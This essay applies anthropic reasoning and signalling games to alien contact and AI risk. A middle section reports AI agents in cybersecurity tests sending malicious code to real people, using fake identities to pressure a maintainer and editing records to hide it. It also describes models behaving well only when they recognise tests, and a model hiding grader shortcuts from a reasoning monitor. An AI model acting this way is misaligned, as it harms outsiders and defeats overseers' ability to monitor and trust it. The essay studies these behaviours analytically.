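Once two civilizations have found each other, the question changes from whether to send a message to whether to attack. *First contact could turn out well for humanity* (Koberlein, 2023) compares this to two strangers who meet while lost in the woods. They would do best to look for the way out together, but each may be tempted to strike first for fear that the other will rob him. This is a Hobbesian trap, in which fear can lead two sides to fight even if neither is aggressive.

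Two people in the woods can talk, but *A Game of Stars* (Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, 2018) argues that two civilizations could not, because words get their meaning from use in a shared context. People can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers and watching what they do, but not by exchanging radio signals with centuries between question and answer. If this is right, a friendly civilization could not send a message that distinguishes it from a hostile one, and fear may drive both sides to attack. The paper concludes that contact is an underestimated existential risk, and that even spreading the location of another civilization would be dangerous.

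This is a game about attack, since messages have dropped out of it. How dangerous it is depends on how well attacks work. In Ou's version, a strike destroys its target with probability *q*, and a target that survives strikes back with the same chance of success. Suppose you think there is a probability *r* that the other side will strike. If you wait, your chance of being destroyed is r × q. If you strike first, it is (1 − q) × q. Ignoring the cost of the weapon, you should strike if

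r > 1 − q

If strikes succeed 90% of the time, a 10% chance of being attacked is enough to justify striking first. If they succeed 30% of the time, the chance has to be above 70%.

This formula also limits the chain of suspicion. Suppose 5% of civilizations would attack in any case, and strikes succeed 90% of the time. A peaceful civilization that fears only this 5% has no reason to strike, so it gives others no additional reason to fear it, and the chain stops. War is still possible, because if each side expects the other to strike, each does better by striking. War is also risk-dominant, meaning that a player who thinks a peaceful opponent is equally likely to strike or wait would choose to strike. With 5% of civilizations certain to attack, this holds whenever strikes succeed more than about 47.5% of the time.

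One of several ways out of the trap is an argument by the philosopher Steven Firth, reported by Koberlein, that we could be reassured about any civilization we met because developing advanced technology requires a great deal of cooperation. However, human societies have often cooperated very well at home while conquering their neighbours.

Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that if we found a civilization close to us, there would probably be many more that we had not noticed, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it were the only other one. Since none of them has attacked us, they infer that something may be preventing such attacks. The civilization we had found could reason in the same way, and if neither side expected an attack, neither would need to strike first.

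This argument uses our survival as evidence, as Jack did when he estimated the rate of volcanic eruptions, and Thomas's defence of Jack supports it. But our future safety depends on what has protected us so far. If the many civilizations refrain from attacking because they fear punishment, we are reasonably safe. If they haven't noticed us, we could lose that protection by transmitting.

### A third party nobody has seen

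The possibility of unseen neighbours weakens the case for striking first, even if we know nothing about their motives. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) examines sixteen treatments of the decision to strike, nine about civilisations and seven from the general theory of conflict. Ten assume a fixed list of players. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, for example, borrow a game between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other six include unseen parties only in simulations, informal arguments, or games in which everyone can respond instantly.

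Two of these treatments are papers from September 2026 by Kwan Hong Tan. One models the Dark Forest as a Bayesian game and finds that a receiver strikes first once its suspicion reaches a threshold that depends on the two civilizations' circumstances. This seems the closest of the models here to a true signalling game, because the receiver forms a belief about the other side before deciding what to do, but it deliberately leaves out third parties. The other paper simulates a galaxy that civilizations enter and leave, and finds that a Dark Forest develops only under some conditions.

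Third parties can make an attack more dangerous for the attacker. *The Dark Forest Rule* (Yu et al., 2015) revises Liu's rule to recommend hiding without attacking, because more advanced civilisations might notice an attack. *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) argues that an attacker escapes punishment only if it has correctly identified its target, hits it, destroys it completely, and provokes no response from anyone else. An attacker that was 95% sure of each would still have about a 19% chance of being punished, since 0.95⁴ is about 0.81.

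The number of civilizations can also have the opposite effect. In another of the sixteen papers, published in 2026, Noemi Navarro and Jean-Christophe Pereau consider many civilizations that would all benefit if someone destroyed a newly discovered planet, but would each prefer that another did it. If a strike costs the attacker *c* and the planet's destruction is worth *v* to everyone, the probability that somebody strikes approaches 1 − c/v as the number of civilizations grows. If the cost is a tenth of the benefit, the planet has only about a 10% chance of survival, even though each civilization is very unlikely to attack.

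Dam's own model is about how confident a civilization can be in its decision when it doesn't know who else is there. The civilization has located one neighbour and can strike it, collaborate with it, or do neither. It aims to survive for as long as possible. Unseen parties may attack the civilization, help it, or strike the neighbour, and what they do may depend on the civilization's choice.

In the worked case, the neighbour is a known aggressor that will attack at every later step. Each attack by the neighbour is 99% likely to succeed, and each strike against it is 90% likely to. The civilization also has a 10% chance of dying from other causes at each step. Over three steps, it can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking therefore gains it about 0.72 of a step, provided that no one else acts. If unseen parties do act, the worst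 they can do is punish a strike and reward restraint, which could put striking behind by almost 0.9 of a step. Striking is certain to remain the better bet only if the probability that an unseen party acts is at most

0.722 / (0.722 + 0.9) = 0.445

The threshold is below one half for every choice, including collaboration, and for this aggressor it falls to 0.039 over two hundred later steps. So if an unseen party has an even chance of acting, reasoning only about the known neighbour cannot show that striking first is best, unless every alternative would mean certain destruction.

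Above the threshold, at least one belief about the unseen parties makes striking the worse choice, but many others still favour striking. The calculation allows for a guardian that protects you almost perfectly if you refrain and an enemy that attacks you only if you strike. Someone with good reason to doubt that such parties exist can still prefer to strike above the threshold. The threshold also rises if unseen parties are too far away to respond quickly. With six later steps, it rises from 0.398 if they can reply by the next step to 0.768 if a reply takes five steps. Because the limit applies to every course of action, it is not an argument for peace, and Dam's paper recommends neither striking nor refraining.

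Like Ou's post-contact game, this model covers attack rather than signalling, so it doesn't explain why the sky is silent. But it undermines the assumption behind the fear in the Dark Forest, that any rational civilization would attack others as soon as it detected them. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) goes much further and predicts that peaceful civilizations, protected by collective defence, would greatly outnumber attackers. If so, the silence is harder to explain, because these civilizations would have less to fear from being heard.

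### Signals that nobody chose to send

A planet that sends no messages can still be detected. Cortellesi (2020) points out in *Reworking the SETI Paradox* that Earth has displayed signs of life for about 4 billion years, first through abundant methane and later through ozone formed from oxygen. Industrial pollutants and city lights now reveal technology as well. The few deliberate messages sent to the stars are a small part of what a distant astronomer could observe. Being detectable is therefore the default, and a civilization that wants to hide has to suppress every sign of itself, though it cannot call back light that left its planet before it decided to hide.

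Cortellesi concludes that transmitting adds no unique risk, since any nearby civilization determined to destroy possible rivals has had ample time to find us. Our survival is some evidence that there are no such civilizations nearby. But it is weaker evidence if they attack only when they detect technology, perhaps because living planets are too common to destroy. Our technology has been visible for little more than a century, so an attacker a thousand light years away could not yet know about it.

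Hiding may also become easier as a civilization advances. De Vladar notes that Earth's accidental radio emissions are declining as technology becomes more efficient, and Lane expects an advanced civilization to be able to conceal an entire planet. So old civilizations might be able to hide, but young ones would pass through a conspicuous period first. For hiding to explain the silence, we would have to be too far away to notice them then, or have failed to look carefully enough. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, stress how little anyone has searched for signs of technology other than radio signals.

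Expansion is harder to hide than a single planet, and even one expanding civilization would have had ample time to reach us. Vidal and colleagues point out that aliens could have visited without our knowing, because artefacts on Earth would probably not survive more than about 4 million years. Hiding could therefore explain why we haven't seen brief visits or small probes, but a civilization that rebuilt planets and stars on a large scale would be much harder to miss.

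The usual objection is that one exception would break a universal silence. Lane replies that one believer in the Dark Forest would be enough to make the galaxy dark for everyone. This would work if the believer found and destroyed every civilization that became visible, but the belief alone would not silence anyone unaware of it. The believer would have to watch the whole galaxy and strike reliably without revealing itself to others who might destroy it. Such a believer would also be a late filter, so this version of the Dark Forest gives us no reassurance about our own future.

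Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any advanced civilization we met would probably be an artificial general intelligence, and uses the Dark Forest as one reason to think it would endanger us. If such machines hide, not seeing them is weak evidence that they don't exist, as with Ivliev's quiet probes.

Liu's second axiom creates a similar difficulty for the Dark Forest itself. If civilizations keep growing, they will eventually compete for the same matter, which is why they are supposed to fear one another. But a civilization that keeps growing also becomes harder to hide. Lane avoids this conflict by supposing that advanced civilizations have stable populations, get the materials they need near home, and want only information from other stars. Such civilizations might stay hidden for a very long time, but they would lack one of Liu's two reasons for attacking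 each other.

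## What the record of AI so far says about its danger

Companies have released many AI systems, and none has destroyed humanity. This is evidence that the risk is small, though it may be very weak evidence. Some people say it shows nothing, because nobody would be here to discuss it if an AI system had destroyed humanity. That argument fails here, as it did for volcanic eruptions, because survival is still more probable if the danger is small.

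Suppose there have been 100 releases, each with the same independent chance *p* of causing human extinction. The chance of surviving them all is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Risk per release | Chance of surviving 100 releases | Likelihood ratio in favour of a 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 1:1 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1.1:1 |
| 1% | 37% | 2.7:1 |
| 3% | 4.8% | 21:1 |
| 10% | 0.003% | 37,000:1 |

Survival almost rules out a risk of 10% per release, but it favours 0.01% over 1% by only about 2.7:1. Someone who began with even odds between those two should now be 73% confident of the lower risk. That still leaves an 18% chance of extinction over the next 100 releases, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is 1%. The dispute about selection effects therefore matters little here, because treating survival as no evidence at all would change these odds by less than a factor of three.

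The 2.7:1 ratio overstates the evidence from survival, because early chatbots could hardly have ended the world and surviving them tells us little about their successors. If the risk instead doubles every ten releases and has now reached 1%, the risks of all 100 releases add up to only about 15%. Surviving them all would be less than 1.2 times as likely in a world where the risk had grown at the same pace but reached only 0.01%. If the doubling continued, the next ten releases would together be as dangerous as the first 100.

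### Incidents that leave witnesses

Incidents that fall short of extinction are better evidence of AI's danger than our survival so far, because they can happen often enough to count and, however dangerous AI is, there will be people to count them. Suppose we should expect ten serious incidents for every extinction. If each release carried a 1% risk of extinction, 100 releases would produce about ten incidents, while at 0.01% there would probably be none. A record with no incidents would favour the lower risk by about 20,000:1, and a record with five would favour the higher risk by about 500,000:1. These figures depend on the assumed ratio of incidents to extinctions, and nobody knows the true ratio.

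By the autumn of 2026 the record included misbehaviour by AI agents, which are systems that work through long tasks on their own. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had published 19 cases involving its agents, most of them from May or June.

Another case comes from a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran in July 2026. It gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network and ran the test 122 times with several models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations in ten of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone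 publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Mistakes in some prompts also made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but the agent also broke them in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

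This is strong evidence against the reassuring hypothesis that present training reliably stops a capable agent from deceiving strangers when its task is hard. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agent seems to have been trying to finish its task, and we do not know how often that kind of persistence would kill everyone.

How common the behaviour looks depends on which runs we include in the total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. A separate review, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which the company's models had accessed real systems without authorization, or about one in 120 million. But the first stage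 of the search, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts, and many of the rest came from tests unrelated to hacking. Anthropic believes such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. That may be right, but which rate matters for the future depends on what people will ask agents to do.

The record also depends on how hard people look for incidents, so a short list doesn't necessarily mean that little went wrong. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but found only three of the four incidents, because it missed a set that also turned out to have internet access. AISI discovered its own incident when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic.

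### Good behaviour under test

Developers can respond to an incident by training a better model and testing it again. AISI (2026) investigated the causes of the July incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full results in a longer report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another newer Anthropic model, in none.

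This looks like a great improvement. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to write, in their reasoning before acting, that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended, though Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or just better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

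If safe and unsafe models both behave well whenever they recognize a test, the result is pooling, as with civilizations that all keep silent. It makes no difference whether the unsafe model is deliberately hiding something or has merely learned to behave better in tests. Suppose a safe model never attacks, while an unsafe one attacks in 60% of the tests it mistakes for real work and in none of the tests it recognizes. If it recognizes a share *a* of all tests, one test without an attack favours the hypothesis that the model is safe by a likelihood ratio of

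1 / (1 − 0.6 × (1 − a))

| Share of tests an unsafe model recognizes | Ratio after one clean test | Ratio after ten clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5:1 | 9,500:1 |
| 50% | 1.4:1 | 35:1 |
| 90% | 1.06:1 | 1.9:1 |
| 99% | 1.006:1 | 1.06:1 |
| All | 1:1 | 1:1 |

Ten clean tests are nearly conclusive in the first row but nearly worthless in the fourth. As models get better at recognizing tests, the same clean record becomes weaker evidence.

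A model can also have a clean record because it lacks the skill to do harm. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered an attack in the 100 challenges, but GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping, while Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. OpenAI's later and more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attacked in 7% and 32% of runs.

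Asking a model what it thinks of an attack does not solve the problem. In another experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of Mythos 5's progress from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. Yet it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

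Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would hurt real people. One of the five was Mythos 5.1, which had been almost spotless in the 100 challenges. The sixth model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it had given the same answers as the others, so the answers did not help to show which model would not attack.

Bad behaviour in a test is more informative, because a safe model should not attack outsiders even there. However, a model might attack because it thinks its targets aren't real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, so its 32% may overstate what it would do outside a simulation. But a model can be wrong about this. Mythos 5 called the real people it targeted "personas", and in later experiments it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained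 a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though any human programmer who uses such an assistant might have such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Much of this evidence comes from models' written reasoning, which is useful only if it reflects what they do. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that damaged this connection. Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic grader without properly doing the task, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

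Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures for a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

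Someone who counted only mentions of shortcuts would have thought the problem was shrinking. Suppose a model mentions a shortcut only when it takes one. At the start of training, only 11.2% of shortcuts went unmentioned, so the absence of a mention was about nine times as likely with an honest solution as with a shortcut. By the end, it was less than three times as likely.

Written reasoning can be incomplete without any such penalty. In the AISI experiments, models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11–57% of the runs in which they attacked. A false justification in the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions seem acceptable.

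### Promises, disclosures and warnings

AI developers send signals about safety too. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses the term "beneficence signaling" for all the ways they can indicate that their technology and methods are good for society. These include statements of principle, test scores, agreements to undergo outside audits, and anything else people can observe, such as what a company leaves unsaid.

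Rosenstock starts from a simple game in which one player sees how a coin lands and sends one of two messages, and a second player has to work out the result. The messages mean nothing at first, but both players gain when the second guesses correctly, so they develop a shared code by trial and error. The same can happen without planning if pairs who communicate well are more likely to survive and be imitated. A message therefore gets its meaning from how reliably it correlates with a fact, whatever the sender intended.

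Developers and the public do not share an interest in accuracy so neatly. A careless developer also gains if people believe it is careful, so it will copy any message that is cheap to send. This is why Rosenstock argues that public commitments to behave ethically cannot signal ethical intent on their own. For a signal to separate the two kinds of developer, we need

cost to a careful developer < gain from a good reputation < cost to a careless developer

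Suppose a reputation for safety is worth $100 million. A page of ethical principles costs almost nothing, so careful and careless developers both publish one. An outside audit might cost a careful developer $20 million in staff time. A careless developer would pay the same, plus perhaps an even chance of losing $300 million if the auditors found something, for an expected cost of $170 million. That is more than the reputation is worth, so only the careful developer would volunteer for an audit.

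The signal works because it costs a careless developer more than a careful one. Expense alone is not enough, because a rich but careless company can afford a large safety department and a small, careful one may not be able to. Rosenstock adds that companies may not be able to send expensive signals and still succeed in a competitive market. People can also learn to produce a signal without the behaviour it should indicate, much as Google's model learned to mention fewer shortcuts while taking more.

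Safety promises are usually weak evidence that a company is careful, because careless companies can make the same promises if there is no penalty for breaking them. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan describe how Google published a safety report weeks after releasing the model in 2025, and how an AI governance expert called the report "meager". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, accuses the company of breaking commitments it signed in 2024. A late report is suspicious only if a developer with good results would have published on time.

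Disclosing incidents is harder to explain as advertising. AISI and Anthropic both published embarrassing accounts of their own tests and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, examine them. This is some evidence of candour, since an outside reviewer with access to the transcripts might contradict the published account. But counts of disclosed incidents are hard to compare. A developer that has published 19 cases might have more dangerous agents than one that has published none, or it might just have searched more thoroughly and reported more honestly.

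A developer that says its technology could be catastrophic may be sincere, but the warning also makes the product sound powerful and the company sound responsible. If the developer would issue the warning whether or not it believed it, we learn little from it. A warning is better evidence if the developer also acts on it at its own expense, such as by delaying a profitable release. Even then, it shows only that the developer believes in the danger, and the developer could be wrong.

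### What survivors should conclude

Suppose that very powerful AI arrives and humanity survives it. Miller and Turchin imagine someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is overrated, in which case humanity survives, and who otherwise gives humanity a 1 in 128 chance, the same as getting seven heads in a row. The odds among survivors are then

0.1 : (0.9 × 1/128), or about 14:1

so survivors should be about 93% confident that the danger was overrated.

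We should not adopt the survivors' confidence now, because we have not yet survived. On these numbers, there is a 90% chance that the danger is real, but almost nobody survives if it is. Most survivors would therefore think the people who warned about AI were foolish, even though the warnings were much more likely to be right than wrong.

Survivors would also know what had happened along the way. Suppose a lucky escape would leave signs of a close call 90% of the time, while an overrated danger would leave them only 5% of the time. Survivors who found such signs should be only about 44% confident that the danger was overrated. Close calls would therefore be evidence after the event for the same reason that incidents are evidence now.

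*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI, so survival need not mean that the danger was overrated or that we were lucky. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research that would make it so. Under alignment, powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us. Under oversight, people reliably detect and disable systems that would destroy us. The paper compares these to slices of Swiss cheese, since each has holes but humanity needs only one to hold.

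To estimate the chance of survival, they ask how likely each safeguard is to work if the earlier ones have failed. The illustrative figures below give humanity a 60% chance of survival. The third column shows how survivors who knew nothing else should divide their confidence among the four stories.

| Survival story | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Survivors' confidence in it | Was the danger overrated? |
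|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 17% | Yes |
| Cultural plateau | 10% | 15% | No, people avoided it |
| Alignment | 30% | 40% | Only if good goals came easily |
| Oversight | 30% | 28% | No, people contained it |

On these figures, survivors should be between 17% and 57% confident that the danger was overrated, depending on how difficult alignment was. In the other cases, survival depended at least partly on precautions, and survivors would be wrong to infer that the precautions had been unnecessary.

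Our survival so far does not confirm any of the four stories, because they concern AI powerful enough to destroy humanity and cover a few thousand years. Such a long period makes oversight especially demanding. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing fatally each year, we would have only about a 5% chance of surviving 3,000 years, although a century without disaster would be quite likely. Cappelen and colleagues also argue that a technical plateau would protect us only if AI stopped well short of superintelligence, since millions of AIs of roughly human ability could threaten us if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons.

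In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues underestimate the alignment story. They expect powerful AI systems to have goals that conflict with ours, but Svarc replies that conflict need not lead to destruction. Nation-states also have long-term goals that conflict with those of many people, but this does not show that a very powerful state would destroy humanity. Pointing out that power is useful for almost any goal is not enough either. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but this does not mean he should always want more. To predict destruction, one would have to show that for a wide range of goals, an AI's best option is to seize power even if doing so destroys humanity.

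This is a fair criticism of an argument that relies on conflict alone, but it does not show that alignment will succeed. If it persuaded you to raise the chance that the danger is overrated from 10% to 50%, survivors with the same starting point should be more than 99% confident that the danger is overrated.

Svarc also complains that the examples of misaligned AI are often trivial, such as a model that asks an unnecessary question before solving an equation, or involve systems built by different methods from today's leading models. The July incident is a better example, since it involved a leading model and real victims. It shows that an agent can pursue a harmless goal by harmful means after training that was supposed to prevent this. But Svarc could reply that an agent that breaks rules to finish an exercise is still very far from one that would destroy humanity for the sake of its goals.

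### Whether future survival shapes the present

Miller and Turchin take seriously the much stronger idea that we can draw conclusions today from the fact that we will survive. This idea comes from quantum immortality, the claim that if every quantum event splits the world into branches, you will always find yourself in a branch where you are alive.

In their thought experiment, which uses the same numbers as before, you guess the tenth digit of π before going to sleep. During the night someone tosses seven coins and kills you unless your guess was right or every coin landed heads. If you wake up, you should be about 93% confident that you guessed correctly. A believer in quantum immortality is sure of waking up, so it seems that this person should already be 93% confident at bedtime, which is absurd because going to bed provides no evidence about the digit.

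We can find the mistake by counting people. Of 1,280 people who try this, about 128 guess correctly. Of the other 1,152, about nine get seven heads. So about 137 people wake up, and 128 of them, or 93%, guessed correctly. At bedtime you are one of the 1,280, and you should be 10% confident that you guessed correctly. If you were certain to wake up whatever the digit was, waking up would be no evidence about the digit, and your confidence should still be 10% in the morning. Miller and Turchin raise a similar objection to their own puzzle, arguing that there is a 90% chance that you guessed wrong, and that in that case you should expect to survive because of the coins.

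You cannot consistently arrive at 93% at bedtime. Quantum immortality also seems wrong about what you should believe in the morning. A friend who was never in danger and finds you alive should be 93% confident that you guessed correctly. You have the same evidence as she does, so it would be odd for you to disagree with her, just as it would have been odd for Jack and Jill to disagree about eruptions.

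Miller and Turchin call the AI version of this idea a "future anthropic shadow". If we are going to survive, we might already see the events that will save us. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) develops this into a forecast. It assumes that AI is very dangerous and will arrive soon, and argues that we should take seriously the possibility of a disaster that sets AI back by years or decades without killing everyone. Its two main candidates are a biological attack linked to AI and a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, where most cutting-edge chips are made. The essay argues that we probably live in a world that leads to a future with many observers, because such futures outweigh those that end soon.

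Neither standard rule supports this. Suppose there is a 13% chance of a war that stops AI, the figure the essay quotes from the forecasting site Metaculus for a US–China war before 2035. Suppose also that humanity survives only if the war happens, and that the surviving world eventually contains 1,000 times as many people. SIA multiplies the odds of war by 1,000 because of the larger population, then divides them by 1,000 because we live so early in it, which leaves 13%. SSA, with all humans in the reference class, only divides the odds by 1,000. The probability of war then falls to about 1 in 6,700, so we should expect not to be rescued.

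Miller and Turchin describe the future shadow as a kind of reversed doomsday argument. Turchin suggests that it might work if selection applied to whole histories, making you more likely to be in a history with more observers, and if you did not then adjust for your place in that history. That is like becoming more confident that there are a thousand rooms when you wake up, then ignoring the number on your door. Turchin concedes that they have not proved the effect exists.

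The essay also supports its conclusion by arguing that surviving civilizations will remember or simulate their past. Remembering people does not create new observers, but simulating them might, and under SIA that would favour worlds with many simulations. In that case, however, we would probably be simulated ourselves, and a war in our simulation would not have to match anything that saved the original civilization.

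Past events also offer little support. Believers have cited a shortage of graphics chips caused by cryptocurrency miners, pandemic supply problems, and the threat to Taiwan. Nobody specified beforehand how many such setbacks to expect, and AI development has accelerated despite them. In a comment on the essay, Turchin adds that if the effect depends on the number of observers, a five-year delay would be far too short. The war would have to hold civilization at about its present level for something like 1,000 years.

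## Whether AI minds count among the observers

Arguments about humanity's place in history usually count only humans as observers. But conscious AI systems would be observers too, and they could eventually vastly outnumber us. If they did, it might seem surprising that we are humans and not AIs. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) concludes from the fact that we are human that we will probably never create superintelligent AI.

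### Weighting observers by the size of their minds

Like SSA, Pereira's argument assumes that we should expect to be typical observers. Animals raise the same difficulty for this assumption as Neal's bacteria, because many animals are probably conscious and they vastly outnumber us. Pruss (2017), in *An argument that insects are not conscious*, notes that there are at least a billion insects for every human, so the fact that we are not insects would favour the hypothesis that insects are not conscious by about a billion to one. Russell Standish made the same point about ants in *Ants are not Conscious* (2008). Pruss doubts that this can be a good argument, but also suspects that it would be ad hoc to restrict the reference class to intelligent observers.

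Pereira keeps animals in the reference class but gives more weight to larger minds. Under the "Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption", you reason as if your present observer-moment were a random sample from all observer-moments, each weighted by how much conscious experience it contains. Pereira compares this to the Earth's surface, where water is more typical than land even though there are more countries than oceans. Bostrom had similarly suggested that a sped-up brain would have more observer-moments per second, and asked in a footnote whether clearer or more intense moments should also count for more.

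The weights can make a large difference. Suppose there are a billion insects for every person, and each has a billionth as much experience as a human. Insects and humans would then have equal shares of all experience, and our not being insects would favour the hypothesis that insects are unconscious by only 2:1. But nobody knows the real weights. Pereira suggests measuring them with something like Φ, the quantity Integrated Information Theory uses for the amount of consciousness in a system. Until someone can do that, the claim that the weights make humans typical is mostly an assumption of the argument.

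Weighting does have the advantage of avoiding a sudden jump between minds that don't count and minds that do. *Disproving The Self-Sampling Assumption Using Horrifying Human Lobster Combos* describes a series of creatures that changes gradually from a lobster to a human. If SSA counts every creature above some line equally, and there are enough creatures near the line, you get extreme evidence that those creatures are just below it. The same would happen with a series of ever more sophisticated machines. Pereira's rule gives minds near the line almost no weight, whichever side they are on.

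Pereira then applies the rule to AI. Following Chalmers, Pereira counts an AI as superintelligent if it surpasses the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human surpasses a mouse. The argument has three premises.

1. If we create one superintelligent AI, then we or other AIs will create many.
2. If there are many, their minds will contain most of the conscious experience in all of space and time.
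3. Since we should expect to be typical, such minds probably do not contain most of it.

It follows that we will probably not create superintelligent AI. The argument would hold even if the AIs were few, since one enormous mind could dominate just as well. Pereira also considers whether future computers might mostly run simulations of people like us, but doubts that this would keep superintelligent minds from dominating.

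The second premise would be false if no AI were conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued for this by imagining a person who knows no Chinese but follows English instructions for writing replies in Chinese. Searle held that a computer likewise manipulates symbols without understanding them. Pereira replies that individual neurons understand nothing either, yet together they make up a conscious brain. Searle also accepted that the brain is a kind of machine, so engineers might still build a conscious AI that works as brains do.

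Even if the argument is sound, it is not especially reassuring, because it leaves open what will stop us from building superintelligence. The task might be harder than people expect, or, as Pereira acknowledges, we might destroy ourselves first.

### A hundred billion humans and a quadrillion machines

Suppose that 10¹¹ humans will ever live, and that the future contains either no AI minds or 10¹⁵ of them, each the same size as a human mind. Under SSA, with humans and AIs in one reference class, you would be certain to be human in the first case and have about a 1 in 10,000 chance in the second. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10,000:1 against the future with AIs, and someone who began 90% confident of that future should lower their confidence to about 0.09%. If each AI had 1,000 times as much experience as a human, Pereira's weighting would raise the ratio to ten million to one.

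SIA cancels the penalty, as it did in the numbered rooms, because it first multiplies the odds of the future with AIs by the same factor of 10,000 to reflect its larger population. Neal's rule also leaves the odds unchanged.

Pereira uses an example from Leslie to answer the objection that future AIs do not exist yet, so we could not have been among them. Experimenters give emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one, even though the 5,000 would not exist yet if you were wrong. The example is persuasive, but the number of people with emeralds is the same whichever century you are in, so SIA gives the same answer. The example supports treating ourselves as random samples across time, but it does not show that we should consider futures less likely because they contain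 more observers.

In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) argue against the penalty itself. Suppose one theory predicts that far more intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere than humans live on Earth, another predicts that there are none, and nobody has looked. They find it absurd to reject the first theory just because it would make humans untypical. Like Lacki, they think the penalty would be right only if someone had actually picked an observer at random. They add that if noticing that one is human counted as a random draw, two human authors could apply the penalty twice. In the AI example, that would turn 10,000:1 into 100,000,000:1. A supporter of SSA can reply that the second author is not an independent draw, since humans can currently write papers only with other humans.

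The physicist Don Page defends the penalty in *Typicality Defended* (2007) but agrees that a high enough prior can overcome it. According to *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), SIA is one way to supply such a prior.

Even under SSA, the penalty may have little to do with our own future. Pereira's reference class covers the whole universe, so the argument is about how often intelligent species create superintelligent AI. Suppose there are a million civilizations with 10¹¹ members each, and one in 10,000 of them creates 10¹⁵ AI minds. There are then 10¹⁷ AI minds, as many as biological ones. If we created another 10¹⁵, the total number of observers would rise by only 0.5%, so the fact that we are human would be almost no evidence against our doing so. As Neal noted about the doomsday argument, the update applies to our species only if the fates of different species are linked.

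The puzzle also arises without AI. Olum points out in *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* that in an infinite universe some civilizations will have spread across their galaxies. Unless such civilizations are extraordinarily rare, most observers belong to them, but we do not. Singh, Rushikesh and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest in *The Universe Learning Itself* that if AIs commonly outlast their makers, a randomly chosen observer may be more likely to be artificial than biological.

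### How we could be human anyway

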